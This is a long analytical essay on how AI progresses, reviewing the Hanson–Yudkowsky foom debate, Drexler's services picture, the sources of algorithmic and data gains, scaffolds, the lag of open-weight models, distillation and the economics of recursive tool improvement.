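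In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of an argument with Hanson. Hanson, as Yudkowsky understood him, thought that one AI system could not improve rapidly in many fields at once, because it would need the knowledge people had built up in each field and special-purpose parts that only a whole market of companies could supply. AlphaGo Zero needed neither. It played better without the human knowledge, and its design was simpler than the earlier AlphaGo's. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than anyone alive, without rewriting their own code. Yudkowsky admitted that he had lost money betting against progress that fast.

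Yudkowsky also anticipated the reply that Go has fixed rules, so a program can generate its own practice games, while the world holds many facts that a learner can gather only slowly. He pointed out that people learn such facts from one another, so Hanson would have to assume that machines can't absorb them quickly in the same way. Yudkowsky wanted everyone to write that assumption down and look out for evidence against it.

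Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool among many. Computers have long sorted lists far better than people can, and linear regression, which programmers build from simpler tools such as matrix inversion, makes superhuman predictions in many fields. None of these tools had brought human-level AI close. In his experience, programmers solve most problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and their main difficulty is managing the complexity. As he had told Open Philanthropy the year before, ecosystems and economies also tend to improve through many small changes. He expected people to find more tools like AlphaGo Zero but doubted that any would be the last one needed.

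Hanson accepted that neither view was easy to disprove. He thought the best evidence would be how complex the strongest and broadest systems turned out to be. One reader named two findings that would move them towards Yudkowsky: a scientific consensus that the human brain is simple and uniform, and a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Hanson agreed that this was the relevant kind of evidence. In his post, Yudkowsky names no result that would change his mind, but he says that if Hanson were right, he would expect slow, field-specific progress that depends on contributions from a large market.

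### Services or one learner

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, gave the most detailed picture of advanced AI as a collection of parts. Its basic unit is the service, a system that does a bounded task, such as translating a document, with bounded resources. Drexler expected developers to keep automating tasks, including those in AI research, until services covered nearly everything. One service would be to develop new services. The collection would then be generally intelligent without anyone needing to build a single machine that could do everything. He also argued that a single general agent would be more complex than a system of services, and that developers should build broad abilities by combining narrower ones. He did not expect this to be slow, because automated research could speed up the automation of other tasks.

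Shah (2019), in a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, compared Drexler's argument to the case for specialised labour, and rejected the argument. He wrote that deep learning has shown that a network trained "end-to-end" on a whole task, from raw input to final answer, outperforms a chain of parts that people designed. This had already happened in computer vision and language, and seemed to be starting in robotics. Shah agreed that services would come first, since structured systems need less computing power, but expected a single system to beat them at most tasks once people could build one.

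In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo objected that many tasks don't divide cleanly, and gave writing his critique as an example. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote, and he couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote the essay. He also thought that services needing similar abilities would probably work better as one system. Ngo allowed that such a system might contain modules, but he doubted whether modules that people specify, or even understand, could compete with those that a network develops in training.

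Drexler published his report a month before OpenAI published GPT-2, and he did not anticipate what became the standard way of building AI. Developers now train a foundation model, a large model that learns from broad data, and adapt it cheaply to many tasks. A later critic of Drexler used round numbers to explain why this matters. If automating each task costs $1 trillion, firms will start with the most profitable tasks and work slowly down the list. If instead a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but the next hundred cost $100 billion altogether instead of $100 trillion. Automation then comes in one big lump, which the critic called the opposite of what Hanson predicted.

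The argument about cost is sound, but how sudden the lump is depends on how quickly models become general. The critic pointed out that GPT-3 was more general than GPT-2, and GPT-4 more general still. The critic guessed that going from a model that can automate a few valuable tasks to one that can do almost everything might take between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much training computation. If developers increase that computation fourfold every year, the change would take about eight to seventeen years.

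In 2023, Drexler looked back at his report and conceded much of this. He had imagined specialised systems behind specialised services, whereas language models provide translation, programming help and medical answers from one general technology. He thought this significantly but not decisively weakened his claim about complexity. He also noted that a general model is easy to specialise, so customers may still see many separate services. That fairly describes the products on sale, but products that share one underlying model aren't independent in the sense that Hanson's argument depends on.

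### Two large changes and many small ones

A general model could itself result from many small improvements in how people train models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said GPT-4 is better than GPT-3 because of a hundred little things rather than a few big ones. A sceptic answered that the main difference was far more computation, along with the engineering needed to use it.

Researchers measure progress in training methods by how much less compute, or calculation, a new method needs to reach the same performance. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown estimated that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image-recognition network, had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for language models had fallen about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They modelled progress as a steady exponential trend, which makes it easy to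 imagine a constant stream of new ideas.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for those ideas by running ablation experiments, changing or removing one component at a time and measuring the effect. They used small Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, and tested components such as how a network encodes each word's position and which procedure adjusts its parameters. Most of these changes improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. All of them together, plus the switch to the Transformer from an older design, the LSTM (long short-term memory network), made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so their effects partly overlapped.

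The team then trained both designs at increasing sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend gives a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute budgets. At 2023 budgets, multiplying the effects of all the changes the team counted gives a 3,360-fold reduction in the compute needed.

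| Change | Saving at 2023 budgets | Share of the total saving, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance between network size and amount of training text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Everything else counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The second row is a correction to an influential 2020 paper, which advised developers to put most of any extra compute into larger networks. The paper's experiments were too small to reveal the right balance between network size and training text. In 2022, DeepMind researchers showed that the two should grow in equal proportion.

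These results are the best evidence that AI differs from the software Hanson had in mind. One innovation accounted for nearly three-quarters of the measured gain, and it helps with almost everything that language models do. The list of changes is incomplete, and many small ones missing from it could explain the gap between 3,360 and the earlier estimate of 22,000. Even if they explained all of it, the two large changes would still account for about 72% of the progress.

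The main weakness is that the experiments were small. The largest network had 29 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter article reviewing this research, calls the extrapolation across about five orders of magnitude of compute heroic. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that LSTMs might scale better if researchers tuned them as carefully as Transformers. When they varied the estimated difference in scaling by 25% in either direction, the two big changes still accounted for most of the gain.

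However, a large innovation need not cause a sudden jump. The Transformer looked like a moderate improvement at first, and most of its value appeared only as developers spent more on compute. By the team's figures, a modern Transformer's advantage over an LSTM slightly more than doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. The compute behind notable models grew about fourfold a year, which widens the advantage by about 63% a year. Even if nobody invents anything new, comparing each year's models with an LSTM would therefore show exponential progress, while comparing them with a standard Transformer would show none. So we can't treat a smooth trend as evidence for many small innovations.

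That spending may matter more than either side expected in 2017. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied how 809 language models from late 2022 to early 2025 scored on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to compute. Compute for the top model rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while advances shared across the field made training only 7.5 times more efficient. At the frontier, AI therefore resembles a software industry in which valuable tools are expensive, so progress follows spending. But the estimate understates the role of architecture, because the returns to compute they measured are largely those of the Transformer. The same spending would have produced less improvement with a design that made poorer use of scale.

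### Data and practice

Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for all AI progress that compute doesn't explain, because much of it comes from better training data.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this on small models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text, then trained models using different combinations of the two. Over the period, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. The 2019 collection held about nine billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, the people assembling such collections searched far more of the web and trained separate programs to select the text most likely to improve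 a model.

As with the ablations, the gains overlapped. If they were independent, the 12-fold and 3.7-fold gains would multiply to 44-fold, but when Patel and Han directly compared the 2019 recipe and data with those of 2025, the saving was about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. They also warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text as well. They think the main benefit of better recipes was making much larger training runs possible, which a measure of efficiency doesn't capture.

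Data helps explain a puzzle in an Epoch AI article about GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two language models released almost six years apart. The author's best guess is that training, including the stages after a model's first general training, becomes about ten times more efficient each year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, yet the two networks have fairly similar designs. Better data and the growing benefit of a few older ideas could account for much of the difference, though the author isn't sure the numbers add up.

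Work on data fits Hanson's account far better than the invention of the Transformer does. The clearest example is training environments, which are simulated settings where a model practises a task and receives a score. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build them, for skills such as navigating a web browser or using Excel to write financial models. Patel doubts that developers would need to train in such skills if they were close to a machine that learns as people do. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including these environments. By 2026 the leading developers were buying from a large market, although Yudkowsky had taken AlphaGo Zero as a sign that powerful AI would not need contributions from one.

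Unlike ordinary software components, though, these environments all go into training the same model. A customer can't buy the Excel skill separately, and practice with spreadsheets may also make the model better at accounting or planning. The more skills transfer, the fewer environments developers need, and the more the process looks like Yudkowsky's general learner. Nobody outside the companies can say how much each environment adds, because developers publish too little about this stage of training. Gundlach and colleagues do cite an estimate for a more general change, the move to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The gain was equivalent to using ten times as much compute in a model's initial training.

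### The software around a model

When an AI model works as an agent, carrying out a long task by itself, it runs inside a program called a scaffold or harness. The scaffold gives the model instructions and tools and sets how often it can retry. If general models were just one component of a complicated product, good scaffolds should account for much of an agent's success.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, statistically separated the effects of the model and the scaffold, using public results from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. The method works only where several models have run in several scaffolds, which left 35 of 166 entries. Among these, differences between models accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, differences between scaffolds for 14%, and particular pairings for 5%. With so few entries, the model's share could be anywhere from 54% to 93%.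 Bulut found a similar split of 88%, 8% and 4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks. Far more of the models there had run in several scaffolds.

Stronger models also seem to need less scaffolding. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 53.6% of the SWE-bench Verified problems, depending on its scaffold. Its successor Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% with a scaffold of about 100 lines of code and 77.6% with a much more elaborate one. This illustrates Shah's point about end-to-end training, since the newer model did not need most of the structure that engineers had built around older ones.

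In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled comparison on 642 harder programming tasks, putting each of three open-weight models into the same three scaffolds. Scores in the best and worst scaffolds differed by less than two percentage points for two of the models and by 7.5 for the third. Changing the scaffold could affect token use much more. One model, Kimi K3, used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 1.3 million in another. But most combinations of model and scaffold solved over 95% of the tasks, which left little room for a better scaffold to raise the score.

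Other comparisons show much larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites tests in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34%, and GPT-5 from 46% to 12%, when testers replaced a scaffold made for software engineering with a general-purpose one. A specialised tool can therefore double or nearly quadruple a general model's score. These results don't really contradict Bulut's, because the scaffolds people enter in competitions are mostly adequate, while the models in them differ widely. Bulut's SWE-bench entries also span three years of rapid progress in models, which makes the choice of model look more important than it would among models released in the same month.

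None of these studies measures how much better a model does with a scaffold than without one. A language model by itself can't open a file or run a program. Even mini-swe-agent, the scaffold of about 100 lines, gives its model a command line, which lets it use the compilers, libraries and testing programs that programmers have built over decades. In the experiments by Dan and colleagues, Kimi K3 spent 30% to 42% of its working time on testing, building and checking code. For all three models, the odds of solving a task (the ratio of successes to failures) were about twice as high when the model ran tests after its last edit. At these success rates, that is a modest gain, such as from 90% to about 95%. Part of the link may be that models run tests when they are already close to a solution. But the results suggest that general models use ordinary software tools much as programmers do, and work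 better with them.

### Forecasts and outcomes

By late 2026, the same general models could prove new theorems, write and repair large programs, and break old ciphers. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks in the benchmark by Dan and colleagues. The tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 range from compiling software to cryptanalysis.

In his 2017 reply to Yudkowsky, Hanson wrote that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress. He said progress had often been rapid in narrow fields but slow on average across all of them. The average was a poor guide because relying on it meant assuming that each field had to make its own progress. A method that improves translation, programming and mathematics together can raise the average quickly, even if most earlier methods did not. This mistake counts against his picture of AI more directly than misjudging how much progress remained would,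 because that picture depends on most innovations having narrow scope.

Hanson was nevertheless right that a broad system needs a huge amount of detail. The test he accepted was whether capability can rise without complexity, and the result depends on whether one looks for complexity in the code or in the trained model. The code that defines a modern language model is fairly short and has changed little in outline since GPT-2. The trained model contains billions of parameters, and researchers understand only a small part of what they do. Hanson expected people to supply the detail by combining tools, but training now supplies most of it, much as Karnofsky and Berger had suggested to him in 2016. People still do a lot of detailed work, but more of it goes into choosing text and building training environments.

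Yudkowsky's central claim has held up better. A few general methods did replace a great deal of special-purpose work, in language as well as in board games. But AlphaGo Zero, which succeeded without using human knowledge, was a misleading model for what followed. Language models learn mainly from what people have written, so the human knowledge that Yudkowsky dismissed turned out to be one of the most valuable ingredients of general AI.

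The assumption that Hanson asked everyone to watch has partly failed. Machines can absorb written knowledge in far less time than people took to accumulate it. Practical skills that nobody has fully written down are harder for them to learn, which is largely why there is a market for training environments. If models learn to pick up such skills on the job, without those environments, Hanson's claim that each field needs its own slow accumulation of knowledge will have mostly failed.

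Drexler correctly predicted that customers would mostly buy AI as help with particular tasks and that useful systems would combine many tools, but he was wrong about the technology underlying those services. Shah and Ngo anticipated that technology better, though they also wrote before anyone had shown how much a single language model could do.

The evidence gives less support to Yudkowsky's expectation that a small team with a general insight could leave everyone else behind. Google's researchers published the Transformer, which is as general an insight as AI has produced. Yudkowsky himself suggested that others might be unable to build their own AlphaGo Zero because Google had chips that were not generally available, or because DeepMind had people who knew unusually well how to use existing ideas. Neither explanation involves a secret theory of intelligence. Of these two advantages, results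 by Mertens and colleagues suggest that chips matter more for the most capable language models.

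## Do leading AI developers keep their lead?

OpenAI once had a long lead in language models. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and then GPT-4 each stayed at the top of an index of model ability for roughly a year. Anthropic and Google began to overtake OpenAI around April 2024, and the lead changed more often after that. By 2026, leads were short, but only a few companies could afford to compete for first place.

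### Three months behind, or ten

The usual way to measure a lead is to compare closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a given score to when the weights of an open model with that score became public. It uses scores from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot. It reached its score 93 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the first closed model to reach its score.

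Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The lag has grown by a day every day since, and will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model. If a new open-weight leader appeared every 90 days, each 64 days behind at release, the average lag would be 109 days. Lags measured on release day therefore understate how far behind open models usually are.

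Epoch AI avoids this problem by averaging the lag over every day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and gets four months. Its rule is generous, because an open-weight model counts as having caught up with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of random resamplings of the test results. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so the gap was not closing.

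The lag also depends on the skill. The table adds results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and results from the UK's AI Security Institute reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The task-length figure comes from Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which uses METR's measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete. The last two rows come from *How far behind are open models?*, which compared models on 17 benchmarks.

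| Skill or test | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Length of task an agent can complete | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking and other cyber skills | 4 to 7 months | UK institute, in Semafor |
| Hacking and other cyber skills | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Nine public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
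| Eight private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The private benchmarks deserve more weight, because developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen. Epoch AI thinks open-weight developers probably tune their models to public benchmarks more than closed developers do. So for work unlike the well-known tests, a lag of six to ten months is more believable than a lag of three.

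These estimates can change quickly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* finds that the gap was the widest on record, 9.8 months, when DeepSeek V3 was released in December 2024, but *How far behind are open models?* finds that it was narrowest at about the time of DeepSeek-R1, a month later. Extrapolating from trends is no more reliable. In Mozilla's figures, the length of task that open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but nothing in Epoch AI's longer record suggests that they will.

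### Turnover at the top

Among closed models, leads are often shorter still. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on April 23, 2026. According to Conffab's *State of the AI Model Landscape*, it led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index until Claude Opus 4.8 overtook it. Claude Fable 5 took first place on June 9, so three models led within seven weeks. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in July that Claude Fable 5 was still first, but its lead had shrunk from four points to one. The top three models came from different companies, and six companies had a model scoring above 50, up from two in early June.

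LMArena, a site where people vote on models' answers, analyzed every leading model since mid-2023. According to Aigazine, it found that models had recently stayed in first place for about 35 days on average, and that most former leaders dropped out of the top five within five months.

However, counting models exaggerates how often companies lose the lead. Anthropic made Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, as well as Claude Fable 5.2, which led Raschka's comparison in December. If a company replaced its own best model every two months, its lead would look unstable on these measures even if no rival ever passed it.

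### Who sells the most

Demirer and colleagues studied sales through OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to hundreds of models. Anthropic's share of all tokens peaked at 50% in early 2025. Google then overtook it, with just above 40% by mid-2025. In late August, xAI took a large share from both with a model for programmers. The ten most popular models of December 2025 handled about 60% of all tokens, and none of them had existed in February.

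Those shares don't describe the whole market. OpenRouter's customers are mostly young companies that build apps, programming makes up nearly half of recent use, and many large customers buy from the developers directly. The team's figures for the share of open-weight models are also inconsistent. In the introduction, the share is consistently below 30%, but in the detailed discussion it rises from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August and returns to 25% by December.

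Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, measures concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and five equal firms score 2,000. The index for the sale of language-model output fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years. This is a large change, roughly from two equal firms to five, but five is still a small number. Demirer and colleagues counted 75 developers of open-weight models on OpenRouter by December 2025, but only ten developers of closed models, and that number had not grown since April. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, counts only four closed providers of any substance.

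Prices fell faster than market concentration did. Demirer and colleagues found that the cheapest model as capable as GPT-4 cost about a thousandth as much after two years, and a journal version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, also reports a thousandfold fall. Closed developers rarely cut the price of an existing model. They tend to release a better one at the old price, so the average price customers pay per token has hardly changed even though the models are much better. As with spreadsheets in the 1990s, much of the benefit goes to users.

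Open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same score, but most customers on OpenRouter choose closed ones. Either the scores don't measure something customers care about, or customers distrust the cheaper models, perhaps because of privacy or weaker support. Habit may also matter. In separate data from Microsoft's cloud service, more than half of firms used a single model in any given month, and most of the rest gave over 90% of their use to one. A new model in Anthropic's Sonnet family drew customers mainly from older Sonnet models. Many customers seem to stay with the same developer even though they often replace their models.

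### How advances spread

Most developers of open-weight models have far less computing power than the leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If a model's ability depended only on training compute, and the leaders' training compute grew fourfold a year, a developer with a tenth as much would be about 20 months behind. Measured lags are much shorter, so developers with less compute must be making up most of the difference in other ways.

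Rivals can catch up by rebuilding what a leader has shown to be possible. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several rivals produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek-R1, took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Once rivals know that an approach works, they can put all their effort into it instead of exploring dead ends.

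Researchers also take ideas with them when they change jobs, much as programmers did in the early software industry. This helps the leaders at least as much as the companies trying to catch up. Some researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies such as Mistral, but others move from universities and smaller companies to the richest ones. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Published research also helps both groups, since the large developers read everyone else's papers.

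Once a developer releases a model's weights, any company with enough chips can immediately sell access to the model. Demirer and colleagues found 14 open-weight models that were each offered by at least ten companies. But a rival that downloads the weights can match the model today and still not know how to improve on it, because the weights don't include instructions for making the next one. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

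The fastest way to catch up may be to train on a stronger model's answers, loosely called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens this way, while about four billion are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. The results are good but uneven. A smaller model, with 32 billion parameters, that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers scored 94.3% on a set of mathematics problems, close to R1's 97.3%, but 62.1% on graduate-level science questions, compared with R1's 71.5%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 33.8% on the science questions.

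Distillation therefore seems to transfer a narrow skill better than broad knowledge. Epoch AI guesses that it reduces the compute a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. That roughly matches the measured lags of four to six months. With compute growing fourfold a year, a developer that far behind is in the position of having about 1.6 to 2 times less compute than the leader. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would therefore need to use it five or six times as efficiently to stay that close.

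### What slows copying

Even a developer that learned every secret behind a new model on its release day would need time to train its own. If training took three months, the leader would have those three months to move further ahead. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, describes several rounds of competitors catching up and leaders moving ahead. Mixtral, an open-weight model from December 2023, brought open models closer to GPT-4 before GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o moved ahead. In December 2024, DeepSeek V3 nearly matched GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier.

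Developers can also stop sharing. Alibaba's Qwen models are among the best-known open-weight families, but in spring 2026 Epoch AI saw signs that the company was moving further towards closed releases. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in a July 2024 essay that open AI was the way forward, but in April 2026 Meta offered its new model, Muse Spark, only as a service. Other companies have become more open, such as Baidu, which gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek-R1 came out. The open-weight gap therefore depends on a few companies' business plans as well as on how hard AI is to copy. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro closed, the gap in December 2026 would have been much wider, even though nobody's ability to build AI would have changed.

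Closed developers could slow distillation by selling their best models only to selected customers. They may also have training data that rivals can't download. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests they could pull ahead by training their models directly on user feedback. A company with more customers would then improve its models faster, an advantage similar to the network effects in older software.

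### Secret methods or more chips?

Mertens and colleagues asked whether leading developers have a "secret sauce", meaning methods of their own that get more performance out of the same compute. They split each language model's score into four parts: the effects of its training compute, the period when it came out, its developer, and everything particular to that model. The period part captures advances that the whole field shares, and the developer part captures the secret sauce. Scores are in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers. A tenfold increase in compute multiplied that ratio by about 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%.

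The best model at the start of the period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30%, and the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85%, a rise of 2.5 in log-odds. Extra compute contributed 2.9, shared advances 0.7, and the difference between the two developers' secret sauce 0.3. GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than is typical for OpenAI, which subtracted 1.3. This is why the team attributes 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute.

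Which developer makes a model matters much more below the frontier. Some developers got as much out of their compute as small developers would from 61 times the amount. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Secret sauce mostly helps developers make small, cheap models, which may partly explain how companies with little compute stay in business.

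The study's estimates are much less precise for the companies that matter most here. Its central estimate is that OpenAI used compute about ten times as efficiently as small developers did, but the standard error is so large that the data fit anything from a fifth of small developers' efficiency to more than 500 times it. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are almost as imprecise. The team also relied on outsiders' guesses about the size of many closed models, left out reasoning models, and had no data after March 2025. So compute alone can explain the progress of the best models in those years, but OpenAI or Anthropic could still have had a large secret advantage.

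Computing power is also unevenly divided. PodRocket cites Epoch AI figures that put Google's share at about 25%, Meta's and OpenAI's at 11% each, and Anthropic's at 6%, all far more than any Chinese developer has. Yet the top three models in Artificial Analysis's July 2026 ranking came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Moonshot, not Google. Google uses its chips for many things besides training its best model, so its share overstates how much compute it devotes to that model. Still, a company seems to need a lot of compute to reach the top group, and having the most doesn't guarantee first place.

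### Room for a few

Like older software, an AI model costs the same to create whether it has a thousand customers or a billion. Epoch AI reports that developers spend most of their compute budget on experiments, and that research costs are the main reason they don't yet make a profit. In April 2026, it expected leading developers to soon have data centres that each cost tens of billions of dollars and contain millions of chips. The American data-centre construction boom was already larger than either the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme was at its peak.

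Suppose customers spend $200 billion a year on AI models, and developers spend half of that running the models for them. If each developer must also spend $25 billion a year to stay at the frontier, the market can support four equal developers. A larger market won't necessarily support more. If the market doubles and developers also double their training spending to win customers from one another, it can still support only four.

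Du estimates that models costing 1% more to train sell for about 0.43% more. At that rate, a model that costs ten times as much to train sells for about 2.7 times the price, so its developer must sell about 3.7 times as much output to cover the training cost, before paying to run the model. Developers with many customers can do that more easily than newcomers.

A few developers could keep their lead without any large innovation. If no single idea improved a model by more than 1%, and researchers published every idea the day they had it, only developers that could afford to train the largest models would be able to combine all the ideas at full scale. Hanson could then be right that innovations are small and widely shared, but wrong to expect a great many teams in many firms to build advanced AI. Four or five developers would build it, with none far ahead of the others.

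Access to chips could also keep some countries ahead of others. Export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, and China's own chip industry is behind. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese developers is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. It is less sure about the longer run, because China may smuggle or rent chips and will probably learn to make better ones. The head of Zhipu AI has said the gap may be growing.

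### Models that only their developers use

Public rankings can compare only the models that people outside the company can test. A developer may hold back its most capable model because it is dangerous, expensive to run, or something competitors could learn from. If the best closed model on sale is four months ahead of the best open-weight one, and its developer had already used it for three months before release, the developer was really seven months ahead, unless the open-weight developers also had better private models. Two closed companies might be equally far ahead of their own released models, or one might have a long lead that nobody else can see.

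Unreleased models can also help their developer widen its lead. A company with the best model and the most chips can run more AI systems as researchers than its rivals. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that the gains from this were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

Faster progress would also make the same lead matter more. At the rate closed models improve in Mozilla's data, a model 4.4 months ahead can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as its rival can. If the length of task that models can complete doubled every month, a 4.4-month lead would mean tasks 21 times as long.

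## What happens when AI tools are used to build better AI tools?

AI developers now use their own models to write code, run experiments and prepare training data for the next models. Long before ChatGPT, Hanson wrote about such loops, in which better tools help people make better ones. He thought they were an ordinary part of technological progress and that the gains from them usually ran out.

### The UberTool company

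In November 2008, on the blog he then shared with Yudkowsky, Hanson asked readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists. A company called UberTool has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It plans to spend millions improving them, use the better versions to improve them again, and keep the main results to itself. It will stop only when its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the exchange that followed.

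Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. He wrote that loops like UberTool's are common. People use one tool to improve a second, the second to improve a third, and the third to improve the first. If the loop is short and each tool helps a lot, the whole set may improve quickly for a while. But these bursts usually end soon, and by his count no more than three in human history substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

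Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962, Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including the work of improving computers. In 1968, his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart understood which tools would matter long before almost anyone else, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. Hanson doubted that seeing modern computers would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need a few big insights and thousands of small ones, which usually accumulate among a large community of people who make and use the tools.

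One team that ran out of money is weak evidence about loops in general. Yudkowsky nevertheless agreed that Engelbart could not have taken over the world, and explained why with a number he called *k*, the amount of further improvement that each improvement sets off. Suppose a compiler makes itself 20% faster, then uses the time it saves to find more ways to speed itself up. If *k* is 0.2, its total gain goes from 20% to 24% to 24.8% and never passes 25%. When *k* is below 1, the total approaches the first gain divided by 1 − *k*, so a *k* of 0.9 would give ten times the first gain. If *k* were 1 or more, the total would grow without limit.

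Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's *k* was low partly because his tools helped people type and arrange ideas, but people still had to do the hard thinking themselves. A tool that made its users 20% more productive might make them only 2% better at inventing the next tool. A small firm also gets most of its progress from outside. If it creates 1% of the progress it uses, making its staff 50% more productive speeds up its progress by only 0.5%. Yudkowsky argued that an AI could escape both limits because it would itself be a mind, and could take over more and more of the thinking, including work that outsiders had done.

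He also discussed a precedent, EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. The program could change its own rules of thumb and even the rules it used for changing them. It won a championship at a war game called Traveller without having played a human before. But its changes to itself then led to fewer and fewer new ones, and Lenat couldn't get it any further.

Hanson asked why only changes to the design of a mind should count as self-improvement, since many past innovations had also widened the range of things people could improve. Yudkowsky answered that most gains in productivity don't help anyone make better tools, and that only the gains that do can build on themselves. That distinction is useful because it leaves researchers something they can try to measure, namely how much advances in AI speed up the work of improving AI.

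### When software does all the research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen once AI could do all the research on AI software, even if nobody added any chips. If progress then kept accelerating, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. The report bases its answer on the returns to software research, or *r*, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. When efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much AI work.

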